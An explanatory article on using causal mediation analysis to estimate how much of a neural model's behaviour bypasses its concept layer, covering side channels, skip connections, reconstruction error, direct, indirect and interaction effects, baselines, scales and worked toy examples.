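# Estimating how much of a neural model's behaviour bypasses its named concepts

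## What is a concept layer, and what does it mean to bypass it?

A concept layer is a set of internal variables in a neural network, each with a human-readable name, from which the network is meant to compute its output. In a bird classifier, the variables might stand for "yellow belly" or "curved beak". Designers build these layers, or look for them in trained networks, because they allow explanations in words, such as "the answer was goldfinch because the yellow-belly variable was high". Such an explanation is accurate only to the extent that the output comes from the named variables. A bypass is any route from input to output that does not pass through the concept layer. Information that takes this route affects the answer but does not appear in the explanation. Causal mediation analysis, a family of methods from statistics and epidemiology, can be used to measure how much of an effect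 takes each route.

A neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. An image, for example, enters as a list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies these by learned weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function, which yields a new list of numbers. Each later layer does the same to the list it receives, until the last layer produces one score for each possible answer. The intermediate numbers are called activations, a single position in an intermediate list is a neuron, and one complete run from input to output is a forward pass. Measurements of bypass rely on the fact that anyone with access to the network can record the activations, overwrite one of them partway through a forward pass, and run the remaining layers on the altered value.

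### A bird classifier with named attributes

Ordinary training does not tie any neuron to a named concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) described a simple way to do this, which has become the standard design. One layer of an image network is resized to have one neuron per concept, and training adds a penalty when a neuron's output differs from the human label for its concept. The first part of the resulting network, g, turns the image x into concept scores, and the second part, f, turns those scores into an answer, such as a species. The prediction is f(g(x)).

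Koh and colleagues' bird task uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. For a given photograph, the first part of the model might output 0.97 for "yellow belly" and 0.02 for "red wing". The second part, a single linear layer, then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. A user who sees that the belly is white can lower the first score and have the second part recompute the answer. The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly. When both parts were trained together, the model misidentified 19.9% of birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and got 3.1% of the attributes wrong.

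In this strict form the model has no bypass, because the image can affect the answer only through 112 numbers. Most later designs relax this constraint in some way, and networks not designed around concepts lack it.

### Three routes around the concepts

Designers add one kind of bypass, the side channel, on purpose, because lists of concepts tend to be incomplete. For example, a classifier that has to recognise reptiles will do badly if its concepts leave out "scales" (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). A concept set is complete when the image holds no further information about the answer once the concepts are known, and real datasets seldom come close. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that the many published remedies share one structure, in which a second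 path (image → unnamed activations → species) runs beside the path through the concepts (image → attribute scores → species). The unnamed part may be a long vector or a switch that selects which of several learned rules the model applies to the concepts.

A side channel can carry more information than its designers intended. Debot and Marra give the example of a single extra neuron that encodes the species label, so that the final layer could base its answer on that neuron alone. They also point out that a model may need the channel even when its concept set is complete. If the answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is present, a linear final layer cannot compute it from the two scores, and training will push the missing step into the side channel. A side channel also makes corrections less reliable. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a direct path from image to answer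 may carry the concept a user is trying to edit. In the design of *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for instance, editing a concept leaves the side channel at its predicted value, so a user may set "yellow belly" to absent while the side channel still carries traces of yellow.

The skip connection is a bypass built into the architecture. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, consist of blocks, and each block adds its result to its own input: x_next = x + Block(x). Later layers therefore receive both the old vector and the new contribution, and, as *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) points out, they can use the old and disregard the new. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Information stays in it until some layer removes it, and one path leads from the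 input word to the output scores without going through any layer. If a designer trains one block to represent named concepts, information can therefore reach the output through that block (input → concept block → later layers → output) or around it (input → later layers → output).

van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, ran into this when they built a concept layer into a forecasting model. They trained parts of one layer to resemble two interpretable quantities, the forecast of a simple linear model and the hour of the day. They then cut the skip connection around those parts, because otherwise any information could have gone past them, and accepted that accuracy might suffer. In some runs they added a third part with no assigned concept. That is a side channel again, but one whose contents they could inspect.

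The remaining kind, reconstruction error, arises when researchers describe a network's activations as a combination of features. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then name these directions, which serve as the features. The approximation is imperfect, so the true activation equals the weighted sum plus an error vector. The later layers of the original network run on the true activation, including the error, but the explanation covers only the features.

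The same remainder turns up in models with concepts built in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, around a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its final hidden vector is a sum of known concepts, of further features that training finds without names, and of a residual that neither group reconstructs. The last step from this vector to the score of each possible next word is linear, so every score splits exactly into three contributions:

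score = (known concepts) + (unnamed features) + (residual)

The exact decomposition is useful because it leaves nothing out, but the named share can still be small. The unnamed features act as a side channel and the residual is reconstruction error, and we have to measure how much they contribute.

Even without a bypass, the score for "yellow belly" may carry more information than its name describes. For instance, the final layer might use the small difference between 0.91 and 0.94 to help predict the species. This is called leakage, though Espinosa Zarlenga also counts side channels as a form of leakage. Separating the two problems matters because removing a side channel does not remove extra information from the scores, and a method that measures what goes around the concept layer will count that information as part of the concepts' contribution.

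### Accurate concepts and an output that does not depend on them

Developers usually report concept accuracy, the share of attributes that a model predicts correctly. High accuracy means that the model's attribute scores agree with human labels, but not necessarily that its answer depends on them. For example, one of Koh and colleagues' comparison models is a multitask network that predicts attributes and species separately from a shared layer. Overwriting an attribute score in this network does not change the species it predicts, however accurate the score was. The network also had the lowest species error of all the models they compared, 16.2%.

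Probes have the same limit. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a network's activations. Koh and colleagues used probes to recover the bird attributes from an ordinary network with 9.3% error, although the network had been trained without attribute labels. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that information found this way may be there by coincidence and play no role in the prediction.

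Concept accuracy is even weaker evidence on the bird data, because Koh and colleagues reduced noise by giving all photographs of a species the same attribute labels, chosen by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model that recognises the species by any means can therefore reach 100% concept accuracy by outputting that species' attributes, without detecting any of them in the photograph.

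Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, a popular design that represents each concept by a vector, computes the visible score from that vector, and passes the vectors to the species predictor. With the majority-vote labels, its concept accuracy was 94.9% and its species accuracy 76.9%. A new linear classifier that received only the visible scores reached 69.7%, about 7 points less. With labels made separately for each photograph, concept accuracy was 79.8% and the gap grew to about 15 points. Some of the 7-point gap may not come from bypassing, because a strict bottleneck model, which has no route around its scores, also showed a gap of 3.6 points with the majority-vote labels. The researchers suggest that part of this comes from differences in how the original predictor and the new classifier were trained. With per-photograph labels the strict model's gap was only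 1 point, so differences in training are a poor explanation for the 15-point gap.

The example also shows that "bypass" has no meaning until the concept layer is defined. In a concept embedding model, the vectors bypass the layer if it is defined as the visible scores. If the layer is defined as the vectors themselves, nothing bypasses it, and the same 15 points count as leakage.

Editing concepts is a better test of whether a model uses them than predicting them is. Espinosa Zarlenga treats editing as the operational check, supplying the correct concept values to see whether the answers improve. But a model can respond to corrections and still take half of its answer from a side channel. Measuring how the input's effect divides between the concepts and the side channel requires changing the input while holding the concepts fixed.

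### Dividing an effect between routes

Medical researchers have long faced the same question. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of stroke from 10% to 6%, a total effect of 4 percentage points. It does this partly by lowering blood pressure and partly by making clots less likely. The drug is the exposure, the change whose effect is under study, and blood pressure is the mediator, the variable through which some of the effect passes. If patients took the drug but each patient's blood pressure were held at the level it would have had without treatment, the risk might fall only to 9%. The direct effect, the part that does not go through blood pressure, would then be 1 point. If patients did not take the drug but their blood pressure were brought to the level the drug would have produced, the risk might fall to 7%, and the indirect effect would be 3 points. Here the direct and indirect effects add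 up to the total, but they may not when the two routes interact.

A small total effect on a network's output doesn't show that the bypass is small, because a contribution through the concepts and one through the bypass may partly cancel. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, retells a classic example of such opposing effects. A birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which themselves promote thrombosis.

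The idea of following an effect along separate routes goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright's path analysis. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, also trace modern causal graphs to Wright's diagrams of the 1930s. Path analysis attaches a coefficient to each arrow. The coefficients determine what each route contributes if every relation is linear, but not if some are non-linear, because the strength of one route may then depend on the state of another. In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland gave an analysis that did not require linearity, using counterfactuals, or what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment. Pearl extended the path-based approach to the non-linear case. The indirect effect was hard to isolate because holding a variable constant could not switch off the direct arrow. Pearl's solution, used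 in the drug example, is to withhold the treatment and give the mediator the value it would have taken under treatment.

These quantities are hard to obtain for patients because, as Robins and Greenland pointed out, holding a patient's mediator at its untreated level would mean observing that patient both with and without treatment. Networks avoid this problem because, as Vig and colleagues stress, one can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention and compare the results directly. Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to large language models, treating individual neurons and attention heads (components that move information between words) as the mediators in a study of gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) credit that work with popularising causal methods in interpretability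 research.

For the bird classifier, the exposure is a change of photograph, say from a bird with a yellow belly to the same bird with the belly recoloured white, and the mediator is the concept layer. If the image changes while the attribute scores keep their old values, any change in the species scores must have come by another route. This experiment tests only the classifier. Koh and colleagues stress the same limit for their own interventions. Overwriting a score shows what the model would have predicted with a different value for "yellow belly", but not what makes a bird belong to its species.

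## How are direct and indirect effects defined and computed in a network?

If we change the input but hold the concepts fixed, the output depends on two inputs, so the notation includes both. Let x′ be the baseline input, such as the photograph of the yellow-bellied bird, and x the changed input, such as its recoloured copy. C(x) is the list of concept values that the network computes from x. Y(x, C(x′)) is the output on input x when we set the concepts to the values they take on x′. It is a single number, such as the score for one species. The first argument is the input to every path around the concept layer, including any side channel or skip connection, and the second gives the concept values. In an ordinary run both arguments come from the same input, so we write Y(x) for Y(x, C(x)).

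Four effects follow from this notation:

| Effect | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(x, C(x)) − Y(x′, C(x′)) | How much does the output change when the input changes? |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(x, C(x′)) − Y(x′, C(x′)) | How much would it still change if the concepts did not respond? |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(x, C(x)) − Y(x, C(x′)) | How much of the change disappears when the concepts go back to their baseline values? |
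| Controlled direct effect (CDE) | Y(x, c) − Y(x′, c) | How much would the output still change if a person fixed the concepts at c? |

The term "natural indirect effect" has more than one meaning in the literature. Pearl uses it for the change in a baseline run when only the mediator moves. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the quantity in the third row. The two can differ a great deal, so comparing published figures requires checking which formula each one uses.

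The two direct effects suit different situations. If the concept detector fails to register the recolouring and the score for "yellow belly" stays at 0.97, a user sees the same explanation as before, and the NDE measures how far the answer moves anyway. If the user instead sets "yellow belly" to absent by hand, the CDE measures how much the photograph can still change the answer. The CDE is the relevant measure for designs like the one in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, where an edit updates only the path through the concepts. Users of that design can also drop the side channel at prediction time, which makes every direct effect zero.

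The natural direct effect can be zero even when the controlled direct effect is not. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor prescribes aspirin in both conditions, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. Similarly, a side channel can have no influence while a concept is absent and a large influence once somebody switches the concept on.

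For a single pair of inputs, the NDE is the CDE with c = C(x′). Over a dataset they differ, because the CDE uses the same concept values for every photograph, while the NDE uses each photograph's own baseline values.

### A toy model

Take a network with one concept C, one bypass activation B, and the output

Y = 2C + B + 3CB

On the baseline input both C and B are 0, and on the changed input both are 1. Three runs are enough for the first three effects:

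| Run | C | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Y(x′) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed, Y(x) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Hybrid, Y(x, C(x′)) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total effect is 6 − 0 = 6, the natural direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1, and the total indirect effect is 6 − 1 = 5. By this measure, the bypass accounts for one sixth of the total effect.

The controlled direct effect (CDE) depends on the value at which we fix the concept C. With C at 0, moving B from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. With C at 1, it raises the output from 2 to 6, an effect of 4. In general, the CDE is 1 + 3c when C is fixed at c. An NDE of 1 therefore doesn't show that the bypass effect will stay small when a user switches the concept on.

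The difference comes from the term 3CB, which contributes only when concept and bypass are both active. Resetting the concept to 0 removes that term, so the TIE includes its 3 points. The pure indirect effect (PIE) omits them because it activates the concept alone.

### Three forward passes

In a real network the same calculation takes two ordinary forward passes and a hybrid one:

1. Run the network on x′. Store the concept values C(x′) and the output Y(x′).
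2. Run it on x and store the output Y(x).
3. Run it on x again, but overwrite the concept layer with the stored values C(x′) before the later layers run. The output is Y(x, C(x′)).

The TE, NDE and TIE are differences between these three outputs. Computing a CDE takes two additional passes, one on each input, with the concepts overwritten by c in both.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, applied this procedure to a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The exposure was a change in a person's recorded race, and the outputs were the predicted risk of a urinary tract infection in young children and of reoffending in criminal defendants. The mediator was one layer of the network instead of a set of named concepts. They stored the layer's activations on both versions of each record,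 then ran one version with the activations from the other.

The hybrid pass must reset the concepts to baseline without resetting the bypass. In a transformer, a concept block adds its output to the residual stream, the running sum that later layers read. Replacing only the block's contribution leaves the rest of the stream as computed from the changed input, as the definition requires. Replacing the whole stream at that point would also reset the bypass to baseline, and the NDE would be zero regardless of what the network had learned.

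Any random numbers must also be the same in all the passes. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) simulates a chain of four decisions, two of which have no influence on the outcome. When the later steps drew fresh random numbers after each intervention, one of the irrelevant decisions had a measured total effect of −0.50, the same as the most important decision. When the later steps reused the original random numbers, both irrelevant decisions had an effect of exactly zero. In large models served to many users, the arithmetic can also vary slightly with server load. Repeating an unaltered run shows how large this variation is, and Mahale's rule is to report no effect smaller than that.

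The result for one pair of photographs is weak evidence about the model in general, so researchers average over many pairs and attach a confidence interval. Anderson and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew a new sample of records with replacement, keeping each record with its altered version, and recalculated the average effect. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. Because the two outputs in a pair tend to be similar, resampling them separately would add variation that the effect does not have. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable point estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

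### Why the third pass is impossible in a patient

We cannot observe the same patient both with and without treatment. This is an instance of what the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, as Cinelli and colleagues recall. A randomised trial avoids this problem for the average total effect, because the untreated group shows what would have happened, on average, to the treated group without treatment.

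In an ordinary medical trial, investigators never observe Y(x, C(x′)), the outcome when a patient takes the drug but the mediator stays at its untreated level. They cannot create a group in that condition without knowing what the untreated level would have been for each treated patient, so they can estimate the average outcome only with extra assumptions.

In a network, the baseline concept values are stored numbers, so the natural direct effect (NDE) can be calculated exactly for one pair of inputs. The confidence interval reflects only which pairs the researchers sampled.

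The hybrid may be an unrealistic state even though it can be run. For example, the concept layer may hold "yellow belly" while the side channel encodes a white belly, a combination that no photograph produces. Computing direct effects in Mahale's simulated chain required holding a later decision at its original value after changing an earlier one. When the intervention did change the earlier decision, the system would have made the original later decision on its own only about one time in ten. Mahale recommends reporting this figure beside each direct effect and treating the division into direct and mediated parts as less certain when the figure is low.

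### A sum that cannot fail

NDE + TIE = TE by definition, because Y(x, C(x′)) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Many studies also calculate the indirect effect by subtraction. For example, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) subtracts a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct and indirect effects therefore sum to the total effect even if the hybrid pass contains a serious bug, such as overwriting the wrong layer.

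Mahale made this mistake in an earlier version of the work on agentic decisions. That version reported, as a check, that the mediated effect matched the total effect minus the direct effect to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. The code had calculated the mediated effect by that subtraction, so the figure measured only rounding error, and Mahale removed it.

The code can be checked on cases where the correct answer is known. Mahale compared the total and direct effects with values worked out by hand for the simulated chain. The toy model above can be used the same way, and correct code should return 6, 1 and 5. Overwriting the concepts in a run with that run's own values is another check, and it should change nothing. A third check uses a network with no bypass. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the input reaches the output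 only through the concept vectors, so the direct effect is zero by construction and any other result would point to an error in the code.

### Choosing the baseline

Even with correct code, the analyst has several choices to make. Evidence from a related problem, circuit discovery (the search for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour), suggests that these choices matter. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with thousands of combinations of settings taken from published work. For 73.2% of pairs of combinations, the conclusions about where the behaviour was located and how many components it involved disagreed. Standardising the evaluation metric reduced disagreement more than standardising any other setting, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. These figures come from one model and one task. Measuring a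 bypass leaves fewer choices because the concept layer is known in advance, but the analyst must still choose the baseline and the output scale.

The choice of input pair determines what information is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Changing it to "The Louvre is in" tests how the model handles the landmark, while changing it to an Italian version tests how the model handles the language and may not affect its recall of the fact. For the bird classifier, recolouring the belly shows only whether the bypass carries belly colour. Replacing the photograph with one of another species tests for all the information in the bypass that distinguishes the two birds, and will often give a larger NDE.

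Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured indirect effects in GPT-2 small as it completed sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. One attention head that helps detect repetition had the second-largest indirect effect of all 144 heads when the baseline prompt repeated no name, but ranked outside the top 26 when the baseline swapped the two names. Both prompts in the second pair contain a repeated name, so the swap changes little of what the head detects.

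Anderson and colleagues altered records either by changing only the race field or by also having a language model revise any features it judged to depend on race. The second change is a different exposure, closer to a different person than to a changed entry in a table. The researchers then used each set of original and altered pairs to find a direction in the network's activations that would reduce the effect of race. With one exception, in which the effect grew, directions from the simple flips reduced the average total effect by 0.089 to 0.154, and those from the revised records reduced it by 0.018 to 0.088. The researchers suggest that flipping a single field can create unrealistic records, so the flips partly capture the network's reaction to odd data. The two sets also differed in size and filtering, so the comparison cannot establish whether this explains the difference.

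The bypass's share of the total effect also depends on the direction of the change. If the toy model's baseline input has C = B = 1 and we switch to the input with both at 0, the total effect is −6. The hybrid run has C = 1 and B = 0, which gives an output of 2, so the NDE is 2 − 6 = −4. The bypass now accounts for two thirds of the change, up from one sixth in the other direction, although the network is the same.

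Some studies avoid choosing a second input by setting activations to zero or to their average over a dataset. This gives Y(x, c) with the same c for every input, so the resulting effects are controlled effects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most networks, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. Rountree and colleagues have better grounds for using zero, because their training pushes the vector of an absent concept towards zero and their final layer ignores a zero vector. The choice of replacement value also affects the size of the measured effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three replacements for selected neurons in the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Values from an alternative input lowered accuracy more than zeros or averages did, because they pushed the model towards a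 wrong answer rather than only removing information.

Even an edit that should not matter changes a network's output slightly, so *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the natural direct effect (NDE) with the effects of a reference set of such edits, such as paraphrases that change about as many words as the edit under study. For photographs, the equivalent might be recolouring a patch of background the same size as the edited region.

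### Logits or probabilities

A classifier's final layer produces raw scores called logits, which another function converts into probabilities. Either the logits or the probabilities can serve as Y, but the function is nonlinear, so the choice can change how the effect divides into direct and indirect parts.

The direct share of an effect can depend on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities, because a step of one logit changes the probability a lot near 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Suppose the toy model outputs the logit for one species against a single alternative. The baseline, hybrid and changed runs have logits of 0, 1 and 6, which give probabilities of 0.500, 0.731 and 0.998. On the probability scale, the NDE is 0.231 out of a total effect of 0.498, so the direct share is 46%, compared with 17% on the logit scale. Subtracting 6 from every logit, as if the species were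 rarer, leaves the effects on the logit scale unchanged, but the probabilities become 0.002, 0.007 and 0.500, and the direct share on the probability scale falls below 1%.

The choice of scale also affects results in practice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL that scored the same interventions using probabilities and using the difference between two logits. A ratio measuring how strongly the effect was concentrated on the last word of the subject was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with the logit difference.

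Effects can be measured in logits or probabilities. Logits are the natural scale for studying how a network combines its routes, because contributions to them are often additive. The difference between the logits of two answers is safer than one logit alone, since a component may favour the right answer by lowering the score of a wrong one. Probabilities are closer to what a user sees. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1, which makes them easier to compare across prompts. If the direct share is large on one scale and small on the other, both figures belong in the results.

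### Signs, averages and ratios

If the bypass raises the score by 2 on one photograph and lowers it by 2 on another, the average signed NDE is zero and the average absolute NDE is 2. The absolute average is usually more relevant for judging explanations because it measures how much individual answers depend on the bypass, while the signed average shows whether the bypass shifts the output in a consistent direction. Anderson and colleagues' fairness score is also an absolute average, but of total effects.

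Absolute values have two drawbacks. First, the absolute direct and indirect effects may not sum to the absolute total effect. For example, a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of −2 give a total of 1, but their absolute values sum to 5. Second, small random disturbances accumulate instead of cancelling out when averaged, so a reference set of harmless edits becomes more important.

Researchers often want the direct effect as a percentage of the total effect, and the result depends on whether they divide before or after averaging across pairs. Suppose one pair of photographs has a total effect of 10 and an NDE of 1, and another has a total effect of 0.5 and an NDE of 0.4. The direct shares are 10% and 80%, which average 45%. Averaging the effects first and then dividing gives 1.4/10.5, or 13%. Dividing first counts every pair equally, however little its output changed, while averaging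 first gives more weight to pairs with large effects and is far more stable.

Vig and colleagues measured gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", and divided each effect by its baseline value before averaging. For "The nurse said that", the ratio was about 0.14, and changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to 13.1, a total effect of about 93. They used proportions because the raw values varied so much between sentences, and their findings held up under other measures. However, a sentence with a baseline close to zero can have a very large influence on the average. A common remedy is to drop pairs with small denominators, as *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) did in one experiment, keeping 229 of 256 pairs. The average then describes only the remaining pairs, so it has to be reported with the number dropped.

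The mediated share can also fall below 0 or above 1 when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. In one of Mahale's worked cases, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the total is 0.30 and the mediated share is 4/3. Capping the share at 100% would suggest that the direct effect was zero, when it actually opposed the mediated effect. Mahale instead leaves the share undefined when the direct effect opposes the total or exceeds it, and reports how many cases were excluded. The effects themselves remain well defined in those cases, and a user of the explanation would want to know about a bypass that opposes the concepts.

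## What if the concepts and the bypass depend on each other?

In the toy model Y = 2C + B + 3CB, three of the total effect's six points come from the term 3CB, which contributes only when the concept (C) and the bypass (B) change together. Dividing the whole effect into a concept part and a bypass part means assigning these three points by convention. One more forward pass is enough to measure the size of this shared part.

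The extra pass is the mirror image of the hybrid pass behind the natural direct effect (NDE). Run the network on the baseline input x′, overwrite the concept layer with the values C(x) stored from the changed input, and record the output Y(x′, C(x)). In the toy model this means C = 1 and B = 0, which gives an output of 2. The four outputs now cover every combination:

| | Concept at baseline (C = 0) | Concept changed (C = 1) |
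|---|---|---|
| Bypass at baseline (B = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Bypass changed (B = 1) | 1 | 6 |

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the change along the top row, where only the concept moves:

PIE = Y(x′, C(x)) − Y(x′, C(x′)) = 2 − 0 = 2

By this measure the concept explains 2 of the 6 points, or 33%. The total indirect effect (TIE) is the change along the bottom row, 6 − 1 = 5 points, or 83%. The two measures differ by 3 points, the mediated interaction (INT), although the network and the two inputs are the same.

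### Two sums for one effect

Subtracting the NDE and the PIE from the total effect (TE) leaves a combination of all four outputs:

INT = Y(x, C(x)) − Y(x, C(x′)) − Y(x′, C(x)) + Y(x′, C(x′)) = 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3

Therefore TE = NDE + PIE + INT, or 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. The two-way sums in common use merge INT with one of its neighbours:

- TE = NDE + (PIE + INT) = NDE + TIE, or 6 = 1 + 5
- TE = (NDE + INT) + PIE = TDE + PIE, or 6 = 4 + 2

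TDE is the total direct effect, the change down the right-hand column of the table, where the concept already has its changed value. Gao, Li and Luo (2020) write out both sums in *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* and use "natural indirect effect" in each, so in the toy model the term can mean 5 or 2.

Adding the direct effect from one sum to the indirect effect from the other does not give the total effect. The NDE plus the PIE is 3, which leaves out the interaction, while the TDE plus the TIE is 9, which counts it twice. Fu (2024) notes in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* that the two versions of each effect are equal in the linear equations of traditional path analysis, which assume no interaction.

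Fu warns about a shortcut that multiplies the exposure's average effect on the mediator by the mediator's average effect on the outcome. Suppose that in one pair of photographs the concept changes by 1 and each unit adds 4 to the score, while in another pair the concept does not change and would add nothing if it did. The average indirect effect is 2, but the shortcut gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. Running the extra pass on every pair avoids this error.

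The interaction also explains why the bypass's share in the toy model rose from one sixth to two thirds when the baseline and changed inputs were swapped. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect (here the PIE) minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. In the toy model, the indirect effect is 2 and the reverse direct effect is −4, so the total effect is 6. Swapping the inputs moves INT from the concept's share to the bypass's share.

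INT is 3 in both directions because swapping the inputs only reorders the four outputs in its formula. In the reverse direction, the total effect is −6, the NDE is −4 and the PIE is −5. Removing either the concept or the bypass removes the 3 shared points, so the NDE and PIE together include that loss twice, and adding INT corrects for the duplicate.

*Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) calls such reversals paradoxical and proposes alternative effects that avoid them. In one of its examples, half the effect of smoking passes through blood pressure, whether a person smokes one unit more or one unit less. A share that is the same in both directions is easier to interpret, but it does not show whether the two routes interact.

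### A switch and a backup

Some side channels only affect how the model uses the concepts. Suppose a species score is Y = 6CB, where C is "yellow belly" and the unnamed activation B determines whether C affects the score. Both are 0 on the baseline photograph and 1 on the changed one. The total effect is 6, but the NDE and the PIE are both zero, so the whole effect comes from the interaction between C and B. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie with the same structure, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins help without the other.

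A user who sees that "yellow belly" has gone from absent to present cannot tell whether the score will rise by 6 or stay the same, even though the NDE of zero makes this side channel look harmless and the concept explains 100% of the effect by the TIE. If B is 1 on both photographs, the whole effect is PIE and INT is zero, although the network still contains the switch. INT can therefore reveal this dependence only on pairs of inputs that change the side channel.

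INT is negative when the two routes duplicate each other. Suppose the output is 1 if either the concept C or the bypass B is 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing either one alone from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and changing both still raises it by only 1. The NDE and PIE are therefore each 1, and INT is −1. The concept explains 100% of the effect by the PIE but 0% by the TIE, because the bypass keeps the output at 1 when the concept returns to baseline. Vaidyanathan and colleagues and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) study interactions between components of language models.

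The output scale can also create an interaction. Suppose a logit equals 2C + B, with no product term. The four runs give logits of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and INT is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.500, 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953, which give an INT of −0.159 only because probabilities flatten out near 1.

### The four-way decomposition

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele connected the NDE to the controlled direct effect (CDE), which fixes the concepts at a chosen value c. The NDE splits into the CDE and a second kind of interaction, the reference interaction. Gao, Li and Luo (2020), in *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators*, express it as a difference between two direct effects, which in the notation used here is:

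INTref(c) = [Y(x, C(x′)) − Y(x′, C(x′))] − [Y(x, c) − Y(x′, c)]

The first bracket is the NDE and the second is the CDE. The full decomposition is then

TE = CDE(c) + INTref(c) + INT + PIE

With the concept fixed at 1, the toy model's CDE is 6 − 2 = 4 and its reference interaction is 1 − 4 = −3. The four parts add up to the correct total, 4 − 3 + 3 + 2 = 6. With the concept fixed at 0, the parts are 1, 0, 3 and 2. The −3 corrects for the extra influence that the bypass gains when a user switches the concept on, and does not mean that something in the network lowers the score.

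| Part | Value at c = 1 | Meaning for a concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | 4 | The input's effect through the bypass while a user holds the concepts at c |
| INTref | −3 | The difference in the bypass's effect between the concepts' baseline values and c |
| INT | 3 | The effect that requires both the concepts and the bypass to respond to the input |
| PIE | 2 | The effect of the concepts' response while the bypass stays at baseline |

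The reference interaction can be large even if no concept responds to the input. For example, two photographs might both show a curved beak, but the side channel uses a rule that ignores beaks for the first and one that counts them for the second. The species score changes but every concept score stays the same, so the explanation would look identical for both photographs. If a user sets "curved beak" to absent, switching rules has no effect, so the CDE is zero and the reference interaction accounts for the whole change.

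*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* introduces this method to clinical researchers because traditional mediation methods assume that exposure and mediator do not interact. A common summary, the "percentage due to interaction", divides the sum of the two interaction terms by the total effect. In the toy model, this is (0 + 3)/6 = 50% with the concept fixed at c = 0 and (−3 + 3)/6 = 0% with it fixed at c = 1, so the percentage is uninformative without the value of c. INT and PIE do not depend on c.

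Subtracting the CDE from the total effect is not a safe way to find the concepts' contribution either. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, discuss this problem in surveys where people choose between invented political candidates. Researchers may compare the effect of a candidate's race when the survey omits the candidate's party with its effect when the survey states the party. The difference combines the effect of race through assumed party with the interaction between race and party. Aklin and colleagues found in their own experiment on mayoral candidates that race worked largely through assumed party, while political experience had a small indirect effect and a large direct one.

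The same mistake is easy to reproduce in the toy model. Suppose the concept is 1 on both inputs and only the bypass changes. The total effect is 6 − 2 = 4, and the CDE with the concept fixed at 0 is 1. Subtracting the CDE from the total effect leaves 3 points that seem to come from the concept, but the concept never changed, so all 3 are reference interaction.

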